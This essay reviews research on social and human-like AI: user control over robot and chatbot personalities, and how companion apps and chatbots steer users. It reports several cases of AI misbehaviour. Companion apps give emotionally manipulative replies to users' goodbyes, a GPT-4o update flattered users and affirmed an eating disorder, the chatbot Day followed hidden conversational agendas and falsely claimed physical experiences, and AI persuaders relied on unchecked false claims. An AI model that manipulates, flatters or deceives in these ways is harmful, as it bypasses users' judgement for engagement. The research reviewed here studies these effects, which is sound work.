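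### Banal deception

Natale doubts that designers could remove the appearance of sociality. He uses the term "banal deception" for deceptive mechanisms so ordinary that people don't notice them or don't think of them as deception. For example, the makers of a voice assistant choose a voice whose tone and gender give it a steady presence in the household. Users respond to that presence even though they know what the assistant is, and its makers need not want anyone to mistake it for a person. Natale and Depounti conclude that designers cannot avoid all deception in machines that communicate, and that they should ask what results from each choice.

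Plain language also relies on social conventions. Natale and Depounti point out that ChatGPT can seem neutral and informative only by following conventions about how an authority sounds. The rewritten answer about sunshine in *Mirages* drops the "I" but reads like an encyclopaedia, which people have long been used to trusting. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky found that human-like tone is associated with signs of low status, so a less human-like chatbot may sound more authoritative without knowing any more. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that phrases like "I'm not sure, but" can discourage people from trusting a system too much, but also make it seem more human.

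Abercrombie and colleagues can accept most of this. They concede that some anthropomorphism may be inevitable, and they too judge features by context, since shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner matters less than confiding in a system sold as empathetic. Being unable to remove every cue does not justify keeping the worst ones. Judging by outcomes is also slow, because the effects of a warm voice may take years of research to establish, whereas a chatbot's claim to have eaten pizza can be recognized as false without a study. It seems sensible to prohibit clearly false claims about the machine by default and to judge tone by its results, which so far are mixed.

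### People who want the appearance

Making machines seem less social would take away something that some users value. Natale and Depounti say that human-like voices have helped people make voice assistants part of their daily lives. Many participants in *Dehumanizing Machines* found human-like replies more natural, easier to deal with and more entertaining, though others called them creepy. Some users also enjoy the social appearance without misunderstanding it. For example, an adult may know that her AI companion's childhood is invented and enjoy it as she would a novel.

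But a user can enjoy a chatbot's fiction without being deceived. Participants in *Dehumanizing Machines* objected less to a chatbot's human persona when the user had clearly asked for role-play. A chatbot could therefore invent a childhood only when a user asks for one. People who enjoy a chatbot because it isn't human, as some of ChatGPT's users may, would lose nothing.

People who ask for a machine that seems social can still be affected by how it seems. Abercrombie and colleagues cite psychological work suggesting that lonely people are more inclined to see objects as human, so those who most want a convincing companion may be the least able to keep in mind that it is a machine. Suleyman could add that the user's consent does not cover other people, who would have to live with any movement for AI rights that such companions inspired. This second reply is weaker, because people are normally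 free to read and write things that might persuade others to support a mistaken cause.

A company that removes affection from a companion for users' own good also takes away some of their control over its personality. A plain style does not give them more control over other things in return. Day, for example, could have written as plainly as a manual and still pursued goals its users never saw.

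## Does giving users control make a machine seem less social?

If a machine seems social only because its user can't control it, giving the user more control should make it seem less social. Participants in the gadget study only read about programmable machines, but researchers have since let people set the behaviour, personality or looks of real robots and chatbots. The robot experiments measured perceived social agency, which is how far people see a machine as an autonomous, authentic and socially intelligent other.

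### A butler with settings

In the film *Interstellar*, an astronaut adjusts the humour and honesty settings of a robot called TARS. Alex Wuqi Zhang, a doctoral student, told the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science that he found this jarring in a robot with such a strong social presence. In *Balancing User Control and Perceived Robot Social Agency* (2025), Zhang, Queiroz and Sebo examined whether settings change how people see a robot. They furnished a conference room as a living room, where 57 participants came home to a robot butler. It took their bags, asked about their day, offered to talk about its own and brought them a snack.

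One group programmed the butler in detail by assembling blocks of instructions. A second group filled in a form with a few broad settings, and a third had no settings. Both kinds of programming brought the butler closer to what participants wanted, but the form preserved its perceived social agency better than the blocks did and made the interaction more engaging. According to the department, people who could program the details came to see the butler more as a preprogrammed tool.

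How much detail users control therefore seems to matter, as well as whether they have any control. Someone who chooses one manner for the whole visit may take it for the butler's character, but may see only individual steps if they set the voice, speed and distance separately for each one.

Another possible explanation is that butlers in the detailed group seemed less social partly because they talked like machines, regardless of who chose their settings. Participants could give the butler a persona, such as a formal manservant, a slangy surfer or a plain "robot", whose instructions told the language model that it was made of gears, oil and parts. Zhang, Queiroz and Sebo's *Supplemental Document* reports that the plain robot made up 52% of the persona choices made with the blocks but only 11% of those made with the form. The robot may have been the blocks' starting option. Butlers in the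 detailed group also tended to move more slowly.

### Sliders for a personality

The second Chicago experiment was closer to the scene with TARS. *Customizing Robot Personality* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 79 visitors to a behavioural science museum, each of whom planned a party with a robot called Nova. Nova was a small humanoid (a NAO) for about half of them and a mechanical platform with an arm (a TurtleBot) for the rest.

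About half of the people with each robot could set Nova's personality. They had a slider for each of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use to describe people (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), with low, middle and high positions. A language model then wrote Nova's lines to match the settings. Participants could adjust the sliders after Nova had introduced itself and again halfway through the planning. The rest had no sliders, and their Nova stayed in the middle on every trait.

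The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales, adjusted for age, gender and familiarity with AI where these made a difference.

| Measure | With sliders | Without sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity, both robots | 4.09 | 5.40 |
| Agency, both robots | 5.14 | 5.96 |
| Agency, humanoid only | 5.05 | 6.49 |
| Human-like social and emotional qualities, both robots | 3.87 | 4.64 |
| Human-like social and emotional qualities, humanoid only | 3.60 | 5.13 |
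| Rapport, both robots | 5.80 | 5.31 |
| Rapport, non-humanoid only | 6.05 | 4.72 |

People who had the sliders saw Nova as less authentic, less of an agent and less human-like, but felt more rapport with it. The sliders lowered the humanoid robot's ratings for agency and human-like qualities but had no significant effect on the TurtleBot's human-like qualities. For agency, the difference between the two robots narrowly missed statistical significance. The gain in rapport came from the TurtleBot. The drop in authenticity did not clearly differ between the robots.

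Zhang and colleagues suggest that a humanoid already looks like somebody, so setting its personality feels like tampering with a person. One participant with the humanoid wrote, "Uncomfortable, it felt odd deciding how the robot would interact with me." The TurtleBot had less character to change. One of its users wanted it "to feel as human as possible", and another compared setting the sliders to thinking about the traits a partner should have.

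This is plausible, but the starting points may explain some of the pattern. Without sliders, the humanoid scored 6.49 out of 7 for agency, which left little room to rise, while the TurtleBot had plenty of room to gain rapport. It is also unclear which robot a companion chatbot resembles. A chatbot such as Day has no face, but it has far more to say about itself than a party planner does.

The sliders made no significant difference to how much people enjoyed the conversation, their attachment and closeness to Nova, how warm and competent it seemed, or whether they wanted to use such a robot again. People in every group enjoyed the conversation a good deal (5.62 on average). If people enjoyed a machine's company less when it seemed less autonomous, one would expect some sign of it in these results. However, Zhang and colleagues had planned the study to detect fairly large effects, so it could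 easily have missed a small one. People can also enjoy planning a party with an assistant that has little or no self, but they might mind this more if they were telling it about a divorce.

### Control or personality?

The session lasted about half an hour, so participants rated Nova within minutes of setting its personality. Replika's users were bothered more by traits they had bought than by traits they had "trained" over months, which suggests that a setting matters less once its effects have become part of a shared history. The experiment may therefore have measured the effect when it was near its strongest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers could leave some time between customisation and conversation.

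The comparison group is a bigger problem. Its members had a Nova with a medium personality throughout, while the other participants had whatever Nova they had chosen. The groups therefore differed both in how much control they had and in Nova's personality, and either could explain a difference in their ratings. For example, the instructions for high extraversion asked for enthusiastic talk with frequent questions and exclamations. A robot that talks like that for twenty minutes might seem fake to anyone, including people who had not chosen its personality.

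Some participants seem to have regretted their first choices. When they could choose again, they lowered the robot's extraversion and agreeableness and raised its neuroticism, on average. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a wish for a more emotionally complex robot, but it could also mean that the first one was too cheerful.

Researchers could make a better comparison by giving each person without sliders the settings chosen by someone with sliders, so that the personalities were the same in both groups. But people who use the sliders also learn that Nova's personality is adjustable, which might make it seem less authentic whether or not they control it. To separate this effect from that of control, researchers would need another group who watched someone else set the sliders. The authenticity scale has a related weakness because it includes a question about whether the robot's personality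 "felt genuine". Someone who has just picked that personality has an obvious reason to say no, however good the conversation was.

### Avatars and borrowed style

A chatbot experiment had a different result, though it also gave users a different kind of control. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 Americans chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. Some got no avatar, some picked one of seven cartoon animals, and some described an avatar, such as a wise old owl in reading glasses, for an image generator to draw.

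People who had invented an avatar felt more rapport with the chatbot than people who had picked one (3.96 against 3.53 on a five-point scale). But neither group differed reliably from people who had no avatar, so the gap may be due as much to the dullness of picking from a gallery as to the pleasure of creating something. The avatars had no significant effect on how human-like or socially present the chatbot seemed. That is not very surprising, because users who design an avatar do not decide what the chatbot says. Giving users control over a chatbot's looks can therefore leave it seeming just as social.

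Brandt and Wang also varied something that users neither controlled nor knew about. For half of the participants, a program analysed the pronouns, articles and other small words in their last five messages and then prompted the chatbot to adopt a matching tone. Participants rated the adapting chatbot as less human-like, less personal, less satisfying and even less adaptive (3.74 against 4.14) than one with a steady style.

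Brandt and Wang suspect that the shifts in tone made the chatbot seem incoherent, although they did not measure coherence directly. If they are right, the result counts against the idea that unpredictability makes a machine seem human. It counts less clearly against the idea that independence makes it seem human, because a chatbot that copies its user's style shows little independence.

### Customisation outside the laboratory

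Outside experiments, people can keep their settings for months. In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 169 people who had made lasting customisations to a chatbot, most often ChatGPT. Most used it mainly for practical tasks, but 40% gave emotional support or companionship as a reason for customising it. Many said that customisation had made the relationship closer or given them a sense of ownership. Others said it had not affected the relationship at all, because the same system was beneath "whatever shell I created".

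One participant described the trade-off between sociality and control much as critics of human-like design would, but as a personal preference: "I'd rather it be colder, so I feel a bit more in control." Others gave up some control on purpose. About 41% had involved the chatbot in its own customisation, some because they thought it would write better instructions than they could, and others because they felt a friend should have a say in its own name or personality.

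The survey has no comparison group, and people who customised a chatbot and then lost interest in it were less likely to take part. It also measures how much control people feel they have more than how much they actually have. Skjuve and colleagues warn of "pseudo-autonomy", an illusion of individual control over powerful systems. One participant had tried to stop a chatbot's flattery and found it "quite resistant to my instructions".

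*Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) describes people who built chatbots to help them with particular troubles. One participant turned a chatbot into their PhD supervisor when work was going badly and into a little daughter when they were lonely. Another found the characters "vivid and distinct" and said that a chatbot set up as a father could talk like one. These users had chosen the roles themselves and still got something out of the performance.

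The people with the most control are those who build a companion themselves. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had added features such as memory files, timers and tools to general-purpose language models. Nine of them described the result as a romantic partner. The women knew how their companions worked because they had set up the mechanisms, but they still felt that the companions made their own choices.

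One woman had programmed her companion to wake up at set times and given it tools to use. She had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After one wake-up, the companion searched the school's website, apparently to find out what had attracted her to it, and she was moved. When asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered the search, she said that she had programmed the waking, but "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment".

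She had distinguished the occasion to act, which came from her, from the choice of what to do, which she credited to the companion. Feng and colleagues also inspected the code of 12 openly available systems, including companions and ordinary assistants, and found the same division. The code creates an occasion to act, such as a timer going off, and the language model's output determines what the system does. It was therefore not arbitrary that these women saw autonomy in the choice, although having an option does not mean that the model wanted anything.

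Some of the women later gave their companions more freedom. One deleted much of her instructions after her companion described them as too controlling. Another created a file where hers could record its preferences, explaining that she had come to see it as a partner and that otherwise she could just have had it generate whatever she wanted. But the women kept control over what mattered to them. One restricted her companion to reading files after it changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection.

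Feng and colleagues looked for people with a lasting relationship with a companion they had built or modified, so the interviews cannot show how common such experiences are. Someone whose companion stopped seeming alive after she saw its code would not have qualified.

### Who programs the robot

A user who sets the terms and lets the machine act is close to Shneiderman's ideal. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) examined whether such a user would feel in control by asking 21 people about household robots. Participants watched a video of a robot and read descriptions of four versions. The first acted by itself as its manufacturer had programmed it. The second learned from the user's demonstrations and then acted by itself. A professional operated the third by remote control, and the user operated the fourth. For each version, participants rated on a five-point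 scale how much control, free will and responsibility, among other things, they would feel they had.

Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings. For someone who has not said that they trust the third party, it comes to

sense of control = 3.37 − 0.87A − 2.00T + 0.98AT

where A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 if not, and T is 1 if a third party programs or operates it and 0 if not. The robot that the user operates scores about 3.4, and the one that the user has programmed scores 2.5. The manufacturer's autonomous robot scores only 1.5 and the professional's remote-controlled one 1.4. Other people's involvement therefore cost participants more of their sense of control than the robot's autonomy did. Once a third party was in charge, it made almost no difference whether the robot acted by itself. Trust helped considerably, since the model adds 1.25 points for people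 who said they trusted the third party.

This is some of the most direct support for Shneiderman's claim that automation and control need not trade off one for one. Yang and colleagues conclude that users who program a robot keep their sense of control, but this slightly overstates the result, because 2.5 is below the middle of the scale and nearly a point below the score for the robot that users operate themselves. The robot that learned from demonstrations also came with a controller that let dissatisfied users take over, so some of its advantage may have come from the controller and not from the programming. The participants, all aged 18 to 34 and mostly women, were imagining how they would feel.

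Participants' preferences depended on the task. Most were happy with an autonomous robot for watering plants and fetching the mail, but they overwhelmingly wanted to operate the robot themselves when it was preparing a snack for a child with allergies. For the most social task, playing board games with their ill mother while they were away, the most common first choice was again a robot they would operate themselves. One participant thought the mother would be less lonely if a person controlled the robot, whether that was the participant or someone else. Some preferred the robot they had taught for a similar reason, because it would represent them better. They seem to have wanted the robot to let them keep their mother company from a distance, so whether it had a character of its own would not have mattered.

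### When Day seemed to have a will

Day's users had no settings to adjust, but their month with the chatbot helps show what makes a machine seem to act for itself. Yun and colleagues report that 11 of the 22 participants sometimes felt that Day had its own agenda. One woman asked it to call the man she was with her "partner" instead of her "boyfriend." Day kept saying "boyfriend" and explained that "partner" felt too formal, which seemed like stubbornness rather than a software bug.

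Another participant tried to end a topic and was startled when Day protested that it was invested now. He saw this as unlike how a tool behaves. A third liked being interrupted. She said that when she was upset, ChatGPT agreed with everything and she would spiral, whereas Day said it was more curious about something else. This was what she meant by its having a mind of its own.

Participants reacted differently to Day's two hidden strategies. When Day pressed for depth, they saw more intention in it and sometimes felt pushed. When it acted bored and changed the subject, they felt it was taking over the conversation. One man found the persistent Day more personable because it seemed to want to know more, though he complained that it didn't know when to stop.

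All of this fits Natale and Depounti's suspicion that a machine seems social partly by resisting its user. But the same participants noticed when the resistance was mechanical. Eight thought Day seemed fake when it kept returning to old topics, and it began to look to them more like a script than a partner. Five objected to its stories about doing physical things. One woman said that Day's claim to have had lunch should have made her more immersed but "had the opposite effect". She had no control over that remark, and it was lifelike, but it reminded her that she was talking to a machine. Three other participants corrected such claims and were satisfied when Day adjusted, so a little control improved the conversation for them.

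In the closing interview, participants reread their chats, compared them with other people's, and then saw Day's hidden notes and goals. Their reactions to the notes and goals were mixed. One woman concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another said that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works in order to vacuum. One man approved of the hidden plan because it had kept Day from being a "wet blanket", but he would rather not have known about it, since he would now always be looking for hooks. Yun and colleagues respond to this disagreement by proposing "translucent design", which would show a system's workings only to users who ask.

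Half of the participants looked back more critically at moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One had thought Day noticed she wanted to keep things light, but the strategy it was using at the time never went deeper with anyone. But 16 of the 22 still credited Day with responding to them, and participants kept saying it "wanted depth" or had "decided to move on".

The reveal partly fills the gap in the slider experiment because it gave people knowledge of the settings without control over them. That knowledge weakened the impression of a social other for some people and left it largely intact for many. But the reveal came after their last conversation with Day, so the study cannot show whether people would still confide in Day after seeing its instructions. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much either strategy contributed to Day's apparent will.

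### What happens to the premises

The second premise of the numbered argument is that conduct seems to be a machine's own only if the user did not determine it. The Chicago experiments support a weaker version, in which determining more of a robot's conduct makes the robot seem less of an agent, at least if it looks human and the user has just done so. They don't support the "only" in the premise, because robots with sliders still scored above the middle of the scale for agency, and their users had set their personality but not their sentences.

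The third premise, that high control means determining what the machine does, has weaker support. The woman whose companion searched the school's website had decided when it would run and what it could use, but she credited it with a decision because she had left that decision to it. In Yang and colleagues' survey, people expected to keep a fair part of their sense of control over a robot that acted by itself on their instructions. Both results favour Shneiderman's view that people can exercise control by setting limits and goals, though neither shows that users of a companion chatbot would have as much control as a photographer has over a camera.

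The TurtleBot results raise a difficulty for the first premise, that a machine seems social only if some of its conduct seems to be its own. Users found the robot less authentic when they could set its personality, but felt more rapport with it. "Social" may therefore cover two qualities that can vary independently, seeming to be someone and being good company. Natale and Depounti's argument concerns the first, but many people who customise a chatbot may care mainly about the second, so the loss the argument predicts might not matter much to them.

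For others it clearly would be. The woman who built a file for her companion's wishes wanted a partner who did more than supply whatever she asked for, much as Hegel's master wanted recognition from someone whose recognition mattered. Her feelings support the view that control can be the wrong thing to want from a relationship, but they do not show that the file contained any real wishes.

None of the robot studies measured both sides of the trade-off in the same people. The Chicago experiments measured how social the robot seemed but not how much in control its users felt, and Yang and colleagues measured feelings of control but not sociality. The obvious next experiment would run for weeks, give the comparison group settings that other people had chosen, and measure both outcomes in everyone.

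## Do social machines steer the people who use them?

The experiments with sliders and forms tested whether giving users control makes a machine seem less social. Conversely, a machine's social behaviour could change what people do with the control they have. For instance, a chatbot that pleads with its user not to go removes none of her buttons or settings but makes them less useful to her.

Influence does not always reduce control. Suppose a friend tells the woman whose mother is ill that she looks exhausted and should go home to sleep. If she goes, she has acted on a reason that she could have rejected. If the friend had falsely told her that visiting hours were over, she would also have gone home, but the lie would have bypassed her judgement about whether sleep mattered more than staying. A rough test is whether the influence works through something the person can assess, and whether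 she would accept it if she knew how it worked. Experimenters seldom ask participants this directly, so the evidence has to come from other signs, such as people continuing to do what they have just said they want to stop.

### Staying after saying goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. In some of the longest conversations, the share was above half. A goodbye shows that a user is about to leave, so a company can have its chatbot respond at that moment.

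De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a chatbot and then sending a prepared farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's, 13.5% of Chai's, and none from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The 37% reported in the study's abstract is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. The farewells were scripted, although the abstract calls them "real farewells".

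The audit defined manipulation broadly. About a third of the replies it counted as manipulative suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also say. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, so some possessive replies may have been part of a character's role. The audit shows that manipulative replies are common, but not whether the companies intended them.

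De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effects of the replies. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people only read a reply and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

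| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye (worded differently in the two experiments) | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
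| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The promise of one more thing worked best, partly because anyone who wants to hear the thing has to ask what it is. Participants' ratings suggest that they stayed for that promise out of curiosity. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

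The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them the participant said again that they were leaving, and in 43% the participant answered politely. After the reply about grabbing an arm, one participant offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". These people kept typing even though they wanted to leave, which is fairly good evidence that the replies bypassed their judgement. Politeness at parting makes sense between people because the other person may feel hurt, and a pleading message triggers the same habit whether or not anyone is there to be hurt.

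Curiosity is a harder case because a person could easily endorse staying to hear something worthwhile. But the researchers had scripted Jessie's line before the conversation began, so Jessie had nothing in particular to tell. The participants who stayed out of curiosity were more like the woman who hears that visiting hours are over.

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that this promise worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it does not seem to depend on the user having formed a bond. It also appears to carry little risk for the company, since people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but were no more inclined to quit the app. But the effect was about 80 seconds in a single paid session, and the experiments do not show what happens after many conversations, once users have learned that the promise is empty.

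### Flattery that users asked for

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic (prone to excessive agreement or flattery). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, the model's replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

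The flattery came partly from users' feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI released the update even though expert testers had raised concerns about how the model behaved.

Users gave each thumbs-up freely, but nobody who approved of a pleasant answer meant to choose a model that would encourage a stranger to starve. This resembles what happened to the novelist and his chatbot, except that here one person's ratings affected everyone else's conversations.

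OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to give users "greater control over how ChatGPT behaves". More control should help people who notice flattery and dislike it, but many people may not notice it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often models side with the user. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 11 language models excused the poster in 51% of these cases. Those models are now old, but *FIGS* found that newer ones are often sycophantic too.

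Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that said they were either right or wrong. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the participant's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified.

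Participants who discussed their own conflict with the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes (2.04 and 1.45 points). In both experiments, participants rated the agreeable replies about 9% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the model again.

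Neither experiment included a neutral chatbot. The other chatbot's instructions described the participant's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the gap may be due as much to the scolding as to the flattery. It is also unsurprising that people would rather return to a chatbot that takes their side than to one instructed to condemn them. The "dependence" in the title means trust and a stated intention to return after one session, not an inability to do without the chatbot. In the second experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so the agreeable chatbot may sometimes have been right.

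The experiments give good reason to think that flattery can bypass judgement. Participants described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. But the agreeable chatbot's verdict came from its instructions and would have been the same whatever they had done, like the objections of a chatbot set to a fixed level of disagreement. Someone who wants reassurance could endorse this, but participants who thought they were getting an outside opinion could not, because they did not know the verdict was fixed in advance.

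In the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the chatbot's replies in the tone of a close friend, which made no difference to how right people thought they were. Removing the chatbot's warmth but not its agreement would therefore solve very little. In an exploratory analysis, the agreeable chatbot also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. This may partly explain its effect, since someone who spends eight rounds hearing about their own good reasons has little occasion to think about the other person's.

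### Wanting more of a machine

Flattery and farewells act within a conversation, but attachment takes longer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week study of attachment in 981 people. Each participant used ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Some had personal conversations, some had impersonal ones, and the rest could talk about anything. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

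They detected no significant effect of either the form or the type of conversation on any of the four. This null result is useful because the engaging voice treated people quite differently. Automatic classifiers flagged about 14% of its messages as ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% in text.

Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did worse on these measures, whichever form of it they had. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Participants ended the month slightly less lonely on average, but the chatbot may not have been the reason, since there was no comparison group without one.

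Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the social behaviour more precisely. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a vector v, a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added some multiple of it to the model's internal state h:

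h′ = h + λv

At λ = 1 the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and confided in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. An advantage of this method over written instructions is that participants could not easily talk the model out of the manner being studied.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

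On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. The warm versions also left people 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. Sadness rose over the month for every version, but faster for the warm ones. Both effects were strongest at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28.

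Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure something gives, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a person can come to want something more while enjoying it less. Someone who misses a chatbot because talking to it does her good could well endorse the attachment. She has less reason to endorse it if the pleasure is fading and she gets no other benefit.

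The trial found no such benefit from relationship-seeking. People were in a slightly better mood just after talking to a warm version, but after a month their emotional and social health was the same as with a cold one. The trial also found no sign that relationship-seeking did harm, at least in this general sample. People who had discussed personal matters had very slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who had discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations).

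Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. But anyone's ratings drift a little over four weeks, so chance alone would put a fair share of people in that group. Comparing the versions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 when the warm version was combined with personal conversations. Wanting a chatbot also doesn't mean losing control over using it. The researchers set the daily schedule, so they could not observe whether anyone who wanted more would have tried to cut down and failed.

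At the end, participants could take extra time to say goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had used the chatbot only once. They may have said goodbye out of ordinary courtesy, attachment, or both.

The trial's clearest case of bypassed judgement is a change in beliefs about AI consciousness. After a month with a warm version, people were more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect. The cold and warm versions were the same model with different multiples of one vector, so people who used the warm one had no better evidence about consciousness. Its manner, including its claims to have feelings, changed their beliefs about AI systems in general.

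### Company that helps

Other studies are more favourable to companions. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study it covers, students given a wellness companion improved in general and emotional well-being compared with students who were not given one.

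The review also includes a study in which daily texting with another person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The comparison somewhat favored the human pairs, because they had met briefly in person first and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions.

These results do not contradict the trial by Kirk and colleagues, because the studies made different comparisons. The loneliness studies compare a companion with another activity or with no companion, while the trial mainly compares warm chatbots with cold ones. People may get some relief from having anything responsive to talk to, and added warmth may produce attachment without further relief. If so, designers could make chatbots less warm to avoid much of the attachment while keeping much of the relief. No single study has tested this, and Kirk and colleagues did not find that a month of personal conversations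 improved emotional health compared with a single session.

Most of the people interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with AI companions, thought the relationship had been good for them. One woman said her companion had made her more emotionally stable and better at taking her medication. This is a clear case of influence on behaviour that the person endorses, because it served a goal she recognised as her own.

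Another participant was grateful for some advice but could not tell whether it was right or "just the answer I wanted to hear". Approval of this kind is weaker evidence, because Cheng and colleagues' participants also approved of what they got, and because people whose companions had not helped them are less likely to be in a romance with one.

### Open argument and hidden argument

A chatbot can also change people's minds by arguing with them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Compared with a chat about something else, AI moved opinion by about 13 points, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8, and untrained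 members of the public by 5.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised about 21 pence more per person, and professional fundraisers raised 7 pence more.

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from the length and speed of its replies rather than from charm. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People rated the slower version 7.5 points more human-like, although it persuaded them less. Making the chatbot less human-like would therefore not have made it less persuasive.

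The faster version made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slower one about 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. Open argument is the standard example of influence that respects a person's judgement, because she can weigh the reasons and reject them, but nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, she is still using her judgement, but she has very little reliable information to base it on.

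Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on giving was undetectable after four and a half months.

Participants in such experiments agree to discuss a subject that someone else has chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other ordinary features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they divided the voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (regular payments from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.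 The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden argument would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

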